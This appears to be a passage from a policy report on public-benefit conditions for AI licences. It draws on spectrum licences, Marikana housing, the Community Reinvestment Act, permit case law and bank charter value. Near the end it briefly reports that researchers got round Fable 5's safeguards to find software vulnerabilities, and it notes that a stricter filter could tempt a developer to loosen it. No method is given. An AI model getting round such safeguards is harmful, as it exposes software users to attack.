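The duty in the hospital example could copy much of O2's licence. It might require that by a fixed date, 95 percent of public hospitals nationally, and at least 90 percent in each region, can use the best model the developer sells. It might also require the model to answer 95 percent of requests within ten seconds at the busiest hour of the week, whereas the British licence set its speed requirement for a "lightly loaded" network. A regulator could send test requests from ordinary hospital accounts, much as Ofcom sends out vehicles to test mobile networks, so that it wouldn't rely only on the developer's logs.

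A coverage duty has delivered most of its promised benefit once people can make calls from a remote road. AI's benefits are harder to trace, because a drug developed with an AI model that reaches patients in 2035 may help many people who never used the model. A duty based on a model's response times could therefore be met with little public benefit, much as Dish's network covered most of the country while few people used it.

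Companies will bid hundreds of millions of pounds for a spectrum licence because it keeps others off the frequency. A licence to train a model would not need to exclude anyone. The government would therefore have nothing scarce to auction, and no auction revenue to give up in return for the duty, unless it limited the number of licences, which would protect the largest developers from new rivals. The developer would pay for the duty from its profits or pass the cost on to its customers. A duty that cost £120 million would be a charge on developing AI in that country, and a developer for whom the licence was worth only £100 million would not apply.

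That developer could train its model abroad instead. A phone company has less choice, because to serve customers in Wales it has to put masts there or pay to use someone else's, and each mast transmits on frequencies that the British government controls. A duty attached to commercial sales, like the one suggested for pandemic vaccines, would apply to every developer that wants to sell in the country. A small country would still have to keep the duty modest, because a developer might otherwise choose not to sell there.

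## How benefit conditions are verified, gamed and captured

A small country that attaches a modest obligation to AI sales still has to check whether the developer meets it. The cases so far differ widely in how well anyone could verify the benefit and in what happened when it was not delivered.

| Case | Permission or advantage | Benefit | Measure | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2's 4G licence | Use of radio frequencies | Indoor 4G for 98% of people | Ofcom's computer model | Fine or loss of licence | Delivered |
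| Shared Rural Network, first stage | Spectrum licences | 4G on 88% of UK land | Model checked by road tests | Fine or loss of licence | Three operators on time, the fourth weeks late |
| Dish's network | More time to use its spectrum | A fourth national competitor | Share of population covered | Up to $2.2 billion | Coverage target met, no lasting competitor |
| US children's television | Licence renewal | Educational programmes | Hours a week | Harder renewal | Enough hours, some of doubtful value |
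| March-in rights | Patents on publicly funded inventions | Availability on reasonable terms | An agency's judgement | Forced licence to a rival | Never used |
| Oxford vaccine | Exclusive licence | Doses sold without profit | The maker's own costs | Claim by Oxford | A billion doses by July 2021, then narrower terms |
| Tropical disease voucher | Faster review of another drug | A drug for a neglected disease | FDA approval | None | Drug approved, no duty to supply it |
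| Nagoya Protocol | Use of a country's species | Share of earnings | Contract and permit | Lawsuit, often abroad | About $53 million since 2014 |
| WHO flu contracts | Virus samples | Vaccine and yearly payments | Doses made, money received | Arbitration | Over $200 million paid, vaccine promise untested |
| Chip sales to China | Export licence | 15 or 25% of revenue | Sales records | Loss of licence | Easy to calculate, legally doubtful |
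| OpenAI's restructuring | Consent of two attorneys general | Priority for safety, free use for its Foundation | Reports and meetings | Court order | Some terms met, others hard to judge from outside |
| Australia's Expectations | Faster federal review | Jobs, clean power, cheap computing | None specified | Loss of priority | No known effect by December 2026 |

The conditions with the best results required something that the company could do on its own and an outsider could measure. O2 could build masts, and Ofcom could model the signal. A vaccine maker can pay its yearly share, and WHO can check whether the money has arrived. Both authorities could also still withhold something afterwards, since O2 wanted to keep its frequencies and vaccine makers need new virus samples. The FDA had nothing left to withhold once it had issued a voucher, and NIH never wanted to use its power over patents.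 Dish met a coverage target that outsiders could measure, but coverage was a poor proxy for competition.

The successes look less impressive because the conditions cost companies little and so were easy to meet. Vodafone expected to match O2's coverage without any duty to do so, and $28 million a year is a small sum for the companies that jointly pay it to WHO. AstraZeneca is a partial exception, because it seems to have given up real profit under a contract that outsiders could hardly check.

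South African mining law and American banking law have applied benefit conditions to whole industries for many years, so they give better evidence of what happens when a regulator oversees hundreds of companies.

### Three houses at Marikana

To get a mining right in South Africa, a company has to submit a legally binding social and labour plan, which sets out what it will do for its workers and the communities around the mine. In 2006 the platinum company Lonmin promised to build 5,500 houses for its workers at Marikana by 2011. Amnesty International's *Smoke and Mirrors* found that Lonmin had built three by 2012, while thousands of its employees lived in squalid informal settlements around the mine.

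Under the plan, Lonmin was to build 3,200 houses in the first three years, according to GroundUp's *Marikana*, but it had finished only three by the end of its 2009 financial year. In its report for that year, Lonmin left out the promised figures and blamed the platinum price.

In August 2012 police shot dead 34 striking miners at Marikana. A commission of inquiry under a retired judge, Ian Farlam, blamed a reckless police decision, but also found that Lonmin's failure to deal with housing had helped create the unrest. Lonmin said it had expected workers to buy the houses with mortgages. The commission rejected this, partly because the plan contained a building budget and offered the houses for rent as well as for sale. In the company's own 2008 survey, 85 percent of employees wanted to rent, but Lonmin told its shareholders that most wanted to buy.

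Houses are among the easiest benefits to count, so better measurement would not have helped much. Amnesty International found that the mining department had three people in the province to review and enforce some 250 plans, and money for 20 to 30 site visits a year. At that rate, each mine would be inspected about once a decade. The heaviest penalty, withdrawing the mining right, was too severe to use because it would have closed a mine with about 20,000 permanent staff, including those waiting for houses.

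President Jacob Zuma did not publicly threaten Lonmin's mining rights until December 2016, according to Engineering News' *Lonmin must improve housing plan or face losing its mining rights*. By then the company had revised its plan, replacing the 5,500 houses with rental apartments. The change suited workers who didn't want to buy, but Zuma described the new plan as "broad" in *Update by President Zuma on steps taken by departments to implement Farlam*. A study quoted in Mining Weekly's *We made significant progress in Marikana, says Lonmin* found that Lonmin had converted its hostels by 2017 but had built only 500 additional apartments.

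### A test that nearly every bank passes

The US Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 was a response to redlining, the practice of refusing loans in certain, often poor, neighbourhoods. Regulators examine how well each bank meets the credit needs of the places where it takes deposits, including low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, and give it one of four ratings. They must consider that record when the bank applies to open a branch or merge with another bank.

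Getter (2020) found in *The Effectiveness of the Community Reinvestment Act* that roughly 97 percent or more of the banks examined each year from 2006 to 2018 passed. All 18 banks covered in Reg Report's *March disclosure shows 8 banks rated ‘outstanding’ for CRA* (2025) also passed.

A high pass rate could mean that the law has made banks behave well, but there are signs that the test is easy. The rules set no quota for loans, and examiners give credit for "innovativeness", which has no formal definition. Under the points system that Getter describes, a large bank needs 11 points out of 24 for a satisfactory rating. It could get 9 for good lending and one each for investment and services that "need to improve". Mitria Spotser of the Center for Responsible Lending, a campaign group, told Weinberger of Bloomberg Law that a pass was "pretty easy" to get. The National Community Reinvestment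 Coalition, which represents community groups, tested the ratings against 6,300 examinations. Its study, *Do CRA Ratings Reflect Differences in Performance*, found that measures of community loans and investments tended to show greater differences between the grades, and recommended refining the measures instead of replacing the system.

The Community Reinvestment Act seems to have had a real but small effect on mortgage lending, which disappeared when banks were already lending freely to poorer neighbourhoods. Economists estimate the effect by comparing places where the law applies with similar places where it does not. *Mortgage Lending, Default, and the Community Reinvestment Act* (Ringo, 2023) uses the government's 2003 redrawing of metropolitan boundaries, which changed the set of banks that examiners assessed in some neighbourhoods. Where one more bank came under assessment, mortgage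 lending rose by about 2 percent. *Assessing the Community Reinvestment Act's Role in the Financial Crisis* (Bhutta and Ringo, 2015) describes an earlier study that compared neighbourhoods just above and just below the income line that defines the law's targets. That study found a 3 percent increase in lending from 1997 to 2002 and none from 2004 to 2006, when banks were lending freely to poorer neighbourhoods anyway.

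The evidence on risk is more disputed. In *Did the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) Lead to Risky Lending?*, Agarwal, Benmelech and colleagues (2012) compared banks around the time of an examination with other banks lending in the same neighbourhood and month. The examined banks lent about 5 percent more, and borrowers fell behind on these loans about 15 percent more often. If borrowers would normally fall behind on 40 loans in 1,000, a 15 percent increase would make it 46. The extra lending in target neighbourhoods went disproportionately to people with higher incomes. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as gaming, since every loan in a target area counts regardless of the borrower's income, and a bank can therefore satisfy the examiner by lending to the richest people in a poor district.

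Bhutta and Ringo are more sceptical. Examiners look mainly at loans made well before they arrive, so a bank gains little by lending more just before an examination. Lending to richer people also rose, so something other than the examination may have caused the increase. They also cite a finding that only 6 percent of high-priced loans in 2005 and 2006 had any connection with the law. Ringo found that loans made because of the law were riskier than average because the borrowers were poorer, but hardly riskier than other loans to people on the same income. The law was probably not an important cause of the 2008 financial crisis, though it may have made some banks careless around examinations.

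Banks also made lending pledges to win approval for mergers. Bhutta and Ringo put these at roughly $4 trillion between 1997 and 2005, and there was generally no way to enforce them. A Citigroup director told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that most such pledges "would have been fulfilled in the normal course of business". JPMorgan Chase made the largest pledge, $800 billion, and less than a quarter of the loans were for the borrowers and neighbourhoods the law was meant to help.

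### From money to cures

The benefits that an AI licence might require range from very easy to very hard to check. Payments are the easiest, because an auditor needs only a bank statement. Shares are nearly as easy, because a register shows who owns them, but the auditor should also check whether the public's shares carry votes and whether the fund holding them may sell them.

The developer's machines record computing hours, and an auditor can compare those records with the hospitals' records. The regulator must define service before it can count the people served. A developer could report a million people with free accounts as served when only 200,000 of them used the model last month, or count every patient of a doctor who opened it once.

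Effects such as cures or higher wages matter most to the public and are the hardest to prove. Suppose 100 hospitals get free use of a model, and their deaths from sepsis fall from 1,000 a year to 850. In similar hospitals without the model, deaths fall by 4 percent because of better nursing. The model therefore accounts for about 110 of the 150 lives saved.

The licence condition deserves credit for fewer lives saved, because some of the 100 hospitals would have bought the model anyway. Measuring additionality therefore means comparing them with hospitals outside the scheme, including any that buy the model themselves. If deaths at those outside hospitals fall by 10 percent, the condition has saved about 50 lives. A developer could still truthfully advertise 110, and a minister defending the scheme might cite 150.

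When more hospitals apply than the scheme can serve, a regulator can choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the losers a year later. This gives a fair comparison cheaply. A lottery would be harder to arrange for wages, which also depend on interest rates, trade and the weather. If a licence depended on rising wages, a developer could lose it because of a recession. It makes more sense to tie the licence to hours or active users, and to use studies of the effects when revising the terms.

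### Five percent of a developer's computing capacity

Suppose a licence requires a developer to supply 5 percent of its computing capacity to public-interest users such as hospitals, universities and charities. If the developer has 200,000 AI chips, they provide 1.752 billion chip-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year. The developer therefore owes 87.6 million chip-hours, equivalent to 10,000 chips running all year.

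The developer could meet this total without giving up any paying customers. If 30 percent of its chips sit idle from midnight to 6 a.m., they provide 131 million spare chip-hours a year, far more than it owes. Those hours might be useful to a genetics laboratory running a week-long calculation, but they wouldn't help a doctor seeing a patient at noon.

The developer could also restrict public users to a two-year-old model, so a hospital that wants the current model would still have to pay for it. If the developer runs the old model on old chips that do a fifth of the work of new ones per hour, the 87.6 million chip-hours for public use are equivalent to only 17.5 million on new chips. Or it could give 60 million of those hours to a research institute that it funds and whose discoveries it may use first, leaving 27.6 million for everyone else.

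If the licence states the duty in dollars, the developer can meet it with fewer hours by raising its list price. At a list price of $3 an hour, 87.6 million hours are valued at about $263 million, though large customers pay only $2 an hour. If the developer doubles its list price to $6 but still charges large customers $2, it can report the same $263 million after supplying only 43.8 million hours, which would cost a large customer $87.6 million.

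| Trick | Contract term that stops it | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle night-time hours | Public users have the same priority as paying customers at every hour of the day | Log of when each job arrived, started and stopped |
| Older models or chips | Users may choose any model on sale, and hours on slower chips count for less | Model version and chip type for each request, checked with test questions from ordinary accounts |
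| Affiliated recipients | Hours do not count if the developer owns or funds the recipient or has rights to its results | Published list of recipients, with signed declarations of ownership and funding |
| Inflated list prices | The duty is in hours, or uses the average price that unrelated customers paid | Invoices matched to bank receipts |

These terms should be somewhat flexible. A laboratory that is happy to work at night should be able to accept night-time hours, perhaps counted at half their normal weight. A university with an unrelated research contract from the developer should keep its access, provided the contract is public and held by a different department.

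The figure of 200,000 chips also needs checking. A developer that leaves 20,000 rented chips out of its declaration saves 8.76 million hours, a tenth of what it owes. Electricity bills would help catch this. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts, 200,000 chips need about 280 megawatts. A meter that regularly shows 310 megawatts would give the auditor a good reason to visit. For chips in other firms' buildings, the auditor would need the rental contracts.

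The contract also has to settle what happens to unused hours. Hospitals may take a year to train staff, and if unused hours simply expired, a developer could benefit from making sign-up tedious. If the hours instead carried over for two years, and the developer then had to pay cash for any still unused, it would have a reason to help hospitals get started.

### Routes to capture

A large developer may welcome an expensive condition because it could keep smaller rivals out. If the logs, lawyers and support staff cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a developer with sales of $50 billion, but 10 percent for one with sales of $200 million. The large developer could also present its support for the condition as generosity.

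Regulators usually exempt small firms, but an exemption can leave few firms under the full rules. On 31 July 2026 two of the three US bank regulators, the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) and the FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation), proposed to reduce what the Community Reinvestment Act requires of smaller banks. Banks with $10 billion or less in assets would no longer have to collect and report data on their lending, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Joint Proposal Amending the Community Reinvestment Act Rules* (2026). *Regulators propose overhaul to law governing how banks lend to low-and-middle income* (Sweet, 2026) reports that only 86 banks, about 3 percent, would remain under the full rules. These are the biggest banks, so much of the country's lending would still be scrutinised, but a poor town with only small banks would lose some of its protection. An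 AI licence could avoid a sudden jump in obligations at the threshold by counting only the chips above it. With a threshold of 10,000, a developer with 12,000 chips would owe 5 percent of 2,000, or 100 chips.

Officials can also use a condition to reward friends and punish critics. Banks earn credit under the Act for grants to community groups, and the two regulators want to stop such money from being "diverted to activist causes". They would discourage grants to national organisations and, for large banks, exclude recipients that spend more than 15 percent of a grant on overheads. Cooley's *OCC and FDIC Jointly Propose Changes to Community Reinvestment Act Regulations* adds that recipients would have to commit in writing to how they will use the money. Jesse Van Tol, chief executive of NCRC, which stands to lose from the changes, told Sweet that the regulators were politicising grants and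 that rural areas would see large drops. The written commitments are sensible, and an overhead limit at least applies to every group alike, but what counts as an activist cause will depend on who is in office.

Regulators can also give away their own power. In 2024, after trade associations sued, a federal court in Texas blocked rules that would have assessed banks on loans made far from their branches. OCC and FDIC's *Community Reinvestment Act Regulations* (2026) explains that the two agencies have dropped their appeal and are asking the court for a final judgment against themselves. Their proposed wording would bar future rules from assessing banks this broadly. The agencies can fairly point out that the court thought the blocked rules went beyond the statute. But such a judgment would protect the industry from the next administration as well as the present one.

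Recipients can become the licence holder's defenders. Community groups can delay a bank merger by objecting to it, and some banks have signed lending agreements with them, which gives the groups a reason to drop their objections. Bank money does not always stop criticism. NCRC's members often receive bank grants, yet the coalition still publishes evidence that nearly every bank passes. AI could create a deeper dependence. A hospital that has rebuilt its emergency department around a free model would have good reason to oppose suspending the developer's licence, even over a serious breach. The risk is smaller if an independent body allocates the hours and hospitals keep their records in a form that another developer's model can read.

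### How far a US permit condition can go

American courts have developed a rule against officials demanding unrelated favours in exchange for permits. According to Inverse Condemnation, a property lawyer's blog, one city's chief planner called such favours "the goodies". The rule comes from the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without paying for it, and it has two parts.

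A condition on a land-use permit must have an "essential nexus" with the government's interest in how people use the land. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would let a couple build a larger house on the beach only if they allowed the public to walk across their property. Mondaq's *Permit Conditions And Impact Fees Subject Of Recent U.S. Supreme Court Decision* explains that the commission's stated concern was the public's view of the ocean. A path along the sand would not improve the view from the road. The condition must also be in "rough proportionality" to the project's effects. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), a city wanted part of a shop owner's land for a cycle path but had not shown that her larger shop would bring enough traffic to justify it.

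Two later cases closed loopholes in the rule. *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) applied it to demands for money and to permits that officials refuse because the owner won't pay, according to Commentaries on NY Real Property Law's *Leveling the Playing Field*. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a Californian had to pay a traffic fee of more than $23,000 to put a prefabricated house on his land. California's courts had exempted fees from the rule if a legislature imposed them on a whole class of owners. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that exemption, according to Gibson Dunn's *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024). The Court did not decide whether such a fee must match each building's effects as closely as a condition on a single project must.

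Under the rule, a county could charge a data centre's owner about $40 million if the building needs a $40 million substation. It probably could not demand the same sum to buy AI services for the local hospital, because the building does not cause the hospital's need. Most of Australia's terms on energy and water would pass this test, but its request for cheap computing power for start-ups would probably fail.

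These cases don't directly apply, because a licence to train a model is not a land-use permit. Two other Supreme Court decisions point in opposite directions. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court let the government require a pesticide maker to give up some of its trade secrets in return for permission to sell. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it rejected a similar argument for taking part of a farmer's raisin crop, because selling raisins is not a special favour from the state. A developer would liken its model to the raisins, and the government would liken it to the pesticide. The pesticide comparison grows stronger as models become more dangerous, but that danger is a better reason to require test results than to require free hours for a hospital.

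Legislators elsewhere could limit what officials demand by adopting the part of the American rule that requires a benefit to relate to the permission. That requirement would have ruled out OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California but allowed O2's coverage duty. Applied strictly, though, it would also rule out free model use for hospitals, since training a model does not leave hospitals worse off. A law could instead list the benefits officials may ask for and cap them in advance, so that developers know the most they could owe and officials cannot ask for more.

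### Remedies and their limits

Fixed formulas restrain officials best. If the rate is 5 percent for everyone, no official can ask a developer for a favour in return for a lower one. Formulas work less well for measuring quality, as broadcasters showed when they counted *The Jetsons* as educational programming, and companies will look for loopholes in every definition. The bank regulators propose to let a bank ask in advance whether a particular loan or grant will count. An AI regulator could offer the same service and publish each answer, so that no developer could obtain a private exception.

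The developer should not choose its own auditor. Lonmin's own reports misled its shareholders for years, and an auditor that wants to keep a client may overlook problems. The regulator could appoint the auditor, charge the developer for the audit and replace the auditor every few years. In the computing example, a team of 20 at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year. The hours owed are worth about $175 million at $2 each, so the audit would add less than 3 percent to the cost of the condition.

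Publishing ratings has a mixed record. Bank ratings have been public since 1989, but almost every bank passes, so the ratings give customers and journalists little to act on. Raw figures would be more useful: the hours each hospital received, how long its requests waited and which model answered them. The hospitals should be able to correct these figures before the regulator publishes them.

Penalties have to start small enough that an official would be willing to impose them. A developer that falls slightly short in its first year could supply the missing hours in the second. After that, it could pay more than the missing hours are worth, and it would lose permission to train its next model only if it failed repeatedly.

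The penalty needed to deter a shortfall depends on how often auditors catch it. Suppose the developer supplies only 90 percent of the hours it owes and keeps the other 8.76 million, which it can sell for $17.5 million. A penalty of one and a half times their value would be $26.3 million. But if auditors catch only half of shortfalls, the expected penalty is about $13 million and cheating is profitable. To deter cheating at those odds, the penalty must be more than twice the value of the missing hours, and three times would leave some margin.

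A deposit makes the penalty much easier to collect. If Lonmin had deposited the cost of its houses in advance, at an assumed $20,000 each, it would have lost nearly $64 million by 2009 for the 3,197 it had failed to build. The AI developer could deposit a quarter of the yearly value of its hours, or about $44 million. Borrowing that money at 8 percent would cost it $3.5 million a year. A small developer could provide a bank guarantee instead.

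The money must then go to someone who can deliver the benefit. The South African government promised 2,658 housing units in its own project at Marikana, but after about eight years 544 were complete, according to the latest reports available to Amnesty International (2022). Computing hours are easier to replace than houses because other companies sell them. A hospital that had waited 30 days for its hours could use the deposit to buy them from another developer, without first having to persuade an overworked or reluctant regulator to act.

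## What benefit conditions do to safety incentives

A developer that would lose its licence after a serious accident has a financial reason to prevent one. A benefit condition can weaken that reason, because a developer that must hand over part of its future profit has less to lose. The size of the effect depends on both how much the developer pays and how it pays.

### Four ways to pay $30 billion

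Suppose a licence will bring a developer $250 billion in revenue and $150 billion in costs, both in today's money, so the licence value is $100 billion. Suppose also that a safety measure, such as a second team that tests every model before release, would cut the chance of a licence-ending accident by two percentage points. On average, the measure would save the developer 2 percent of $100 billion, or $2 billion, so the developer gains if the measure costs less than that. The table compares four benefit conditions that each cost the developer $30 billion.

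| Condition | Future profit at stake | Most the developer would spend on the measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| 12% of revenue | $70 billion | $1.4 billion |
| A continuing fixed duty, such as free model use for hospitals | $70 billion | $1.4 billion |
| A non-refundable payment before the licence starts | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| 30% of profit, with safety spending deductible | $70 billion | $2 billion |

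The revenue charge and the hospital duty both end with the licence, so an accident would cost the developer only $70 billion. An upfront payment is gone whether or not there is an accident, so the developer still has the whole $100 billion to lose. The profit share leaves $70 billion at stake but also makes safety cheaper, since every dollar spent on it reduces the public's share by 30 cents. A $2 billion measure then costs the developer $1.4 billion, which is 2 percent of $70 billion. If the measure costs $1.7 billion, the developer will pay for it under the upfront payment or the profit share, but not under the revenue charge or the hospital duty.

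These figures assume that the accident happens before the developer earns any of the profit, that the regulator is certain to withdraw the licence, and that the owners care only about average returns. They also assume that the measure does not delay the model and that the developer can use the whole deduction even if an accident leaves it with no profit. A developer that expects the regulator to withdraw the licence only half the time would spend half as much in every row.

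The payment at the start is a weaker incentive if the developer borrows the $30 billion and has to repay it only out of profits from the licence, a case the table does not show. The owners then stand to lose $70 billion in an accident and the lenders lose the rest, so the most the owners would spend on the measure falls back to $1.4 billion. Lenders could insist on more safety, but only if they can tell whether the developer is providing it. The deduction has a different weakness, which is that developers would try to count ordinary product testing as safety work.

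No version of the condition gives the developer enough reason to be safe if an accident would mostly hurt other people. If an accident would cost the public $1 trillion, the safety measure is worth $20 billion to the public, but the developer would pay at most $2 billion for it. Safety rules are therefore still necessary, although the value of the licence can support them.

### When bank charters lost their value

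Economists have studied this mechanism in banking, where a charter gives a bank permission to operate. For decades, American limits on new banks, branches and interest rates protected the profits of existing banks. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) compared large US banks by their market value relative to the book value of their assets, a rough measure of what a charter was worth. Banks with more valuable charters held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors thought them less likely to fail. Keeley argued that growing competition had reduced charter values and led banks to take more risk.

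Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996) similarly found in *Banks with Something to Lose* that banks with valuable franchises held more capital and took less risk. Neither comparison proves that a valuable charter makes a bank careful, since good managers may make a bank both valuable and safe.

The closest parallel to a benefit condition is the bank capital requirement modeled in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000). Requiring banks to hold more capital puts more of the owners' own money at risk, which encourages caution. But holding capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces future profits and gives the bank less reason to protect its charter. A yearly hospital duty would also reduce future profits, but without putting more of the owners' money at risk.

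Other research suggests that protecting profits too generously can increase risk. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) showed in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that banks with little competition may charge borrowers so much interest that the borrowers take bigger risks. Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2020), in *Bank Profitability, Leverage Constraints, and Risk-Taking*, pointed out that a profitable bank can borrow more and may use the money for risky side businesses. A profitable AI developer could likewise raise money to build faster. The banking research makes the licence-value effect plausible but provides no good estimate of its size for AI.

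An AI developer may also lose its licence because of a rival's accident. If there is a 20 percent chance that such an accident will lead the government to shut down the whole industry, the developer expects to keep only $80 billion of its $100 billion. The safety measure is then worth $1.6 billion to it, before it has paid for any public benefit.

### Hospital hours are easier to count than accidents avoided

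A benefit condition can also draw staff away from safety work. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained that when two tasks compete for a worker's time, rewarding the one an employer can measure reduces effort on the one it can't. For example, a teacher paid for test scores may spend less time teaching curiosity and clear thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the reward for the measured task should sometimes be weak or absent, even if the employer can measure it perfectly.

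Suppose a developer has a licence worth $100 billion, and an extra engineer testing its models for dangerous behaviour would reduce the chance of an accident that ends the licence by 0.002 percentage points. That reduction is worth $2 million to the developer. The same engineer could earn it $1 million by improving its hospital service, so the developer assigns the engineer to safety. If a new penalty for slow hospital service raises the value of the hospital work to $3 million, the developer moves the engineer there. The model is no safer and an accident would be just as serious, but the penalty for slow service is certain and an accident may never happen.

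The developer could hire another engineer instead, and the hospital duty would then cost money but not reduce safety. That is harder when people or chips are scarce. Safety tests, customer services and training all run on the same chips, so a duty to supply 5 percent of them leaves less for at least one of the three. Hospital work could also help safety, because staff who watch the model in daily use may notice faults that laboratory tests miss.

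The regulator should therefore keep penalties for small delays in the hospital service low. It could also require a minimum number of safety staff and chips, and forbid the developer from using them to meet its benefit duty. This minimum would protect resources for safety but wouldn't guarantee effort, since a safety team can run many easy tests. Having independent testers choose the tests would make that harder. Holmström and Milgrom also recommended giving easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people, which is useful advice for governments as well as companies.

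### Regulators with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers doubted that enough was known to be sure that Fermi 1, an experimental reactor planned near Detroit, could run safely there. The AEC approved construction two months later and did not publish the advisers' letter. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, but the accident did not harm the public.

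Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Many of the staff moved with it. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. American reactors became safer over the next decades, but the improvement cannot be attributed only to separating safety work from promotion, because the industry had also set up its own inspection body after the accident.

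A regulator that is responsible only for safety can be too cautious, because people will blame it for an accident but not for a power station that nobody built. Critics have long accused the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of making reactors slow and expensive to license. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

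The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a conflict between raising revenue and overseeing safety. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. It had considered requiring safety management systems since the early 1990s, but left them voluntary while the industry objected. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded there, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The national commission that investigated concluded that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety oversight. It also found that the MMS lacked money and technical expertise, which would have been a problem even if the agency had only regulated safety.

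Within weeks the government decided to split the MMS into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. It made safety management systems compulsory that October, although the disaster probably did more to cause this than the new structure did. In 2016 GAO reported that the reorganised safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. In 2019, after a change of president, the bureau relaxed parts of a well control rule it had adopted three years earlier. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain similarly moved offshore safety from its energy department to its workplace safety regulator.

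Splitting the functions removes a conflict from an inspector's daily work, but it does not provide inspectors or stop a president from prioritizing production. Similarly, an AI safety regulator that never handled the hospital contracts could still face pressure from a health minister who relied on them, or from a finance minister who had already spent the developer's payments.

### Three weeks without Fable

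A government may also have to choose between keeping a promised model available and restricting it. Anthropic at first gave only a handful of organisations access to its Mythos models, because it thought no existing safeguards were strong enough for general release. Less than three months later, on 9 June 2026, it put Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, on general sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

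On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern behind it. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality, it cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its other models available.

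The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts asked for the order to be reversed. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration hoped Fable would return to general release once Anthropic had fixed the problem (InfoQ, 2026).

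The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises government testers early access to important new models and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The deal resembles a benefit condition in which the benefit is safety work, but officials negotiated it under an emergency order and published no general rule that another developer could follow.

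If Anthropic had been required to provide hospitals with its best model, obeying the order would have meant breaching that duty for almost three weeks. The law should state that safety orders override such duties. It should also require a fallback, and Anthropic's older models could have served as one. Hospitals would have had to test the older model in advance so that doctors knew its weaknesses before relying on it.

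The repair created a less obvious conflict, because Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Suppose a licence requires the model to answer 95 percent of hospital requests. A stricter filter could push the developer below that target, and the easiest solution would be to loosen the filter. The regulator should exclude requests the filter blocks when it calculates that percentage, but check that hospitals are not refused more often than paying customers who ask for the same things.

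The wording of an access duty also matters for security. A duty to supply "the most capable model" could have forced Anthropic to give thousands of institutions the restricted Mythos 5, whereas a duty to supply the best model on general sale would have covered only Fable 5. Anthropic kept this two-tier system in September, when it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A public hospital with a good reason to use the restricted version should be able to apply for it, but should have to pass the same security checks as a company.

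### Sharing the prize to slow the race

High future profits can encourage safety, but in a race they can also encourage risk-taking, because the winner may collect most of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally. The danger then no longer affects each competitor's decision, and the fear of losing dominates. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this worry. Participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development.

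Making the prize smaller could therefore reduce risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests whether the Windfall Clause's profit-sharing pledge would do this. In its model, which extends an earlier one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each company has some capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that everyone avoids disaster.

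How much a company will risk depends on how much it minds losing. In the model, this is rated from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the company considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster. When companies know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by this rating, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a company with a lead of 0.2 and a rating of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

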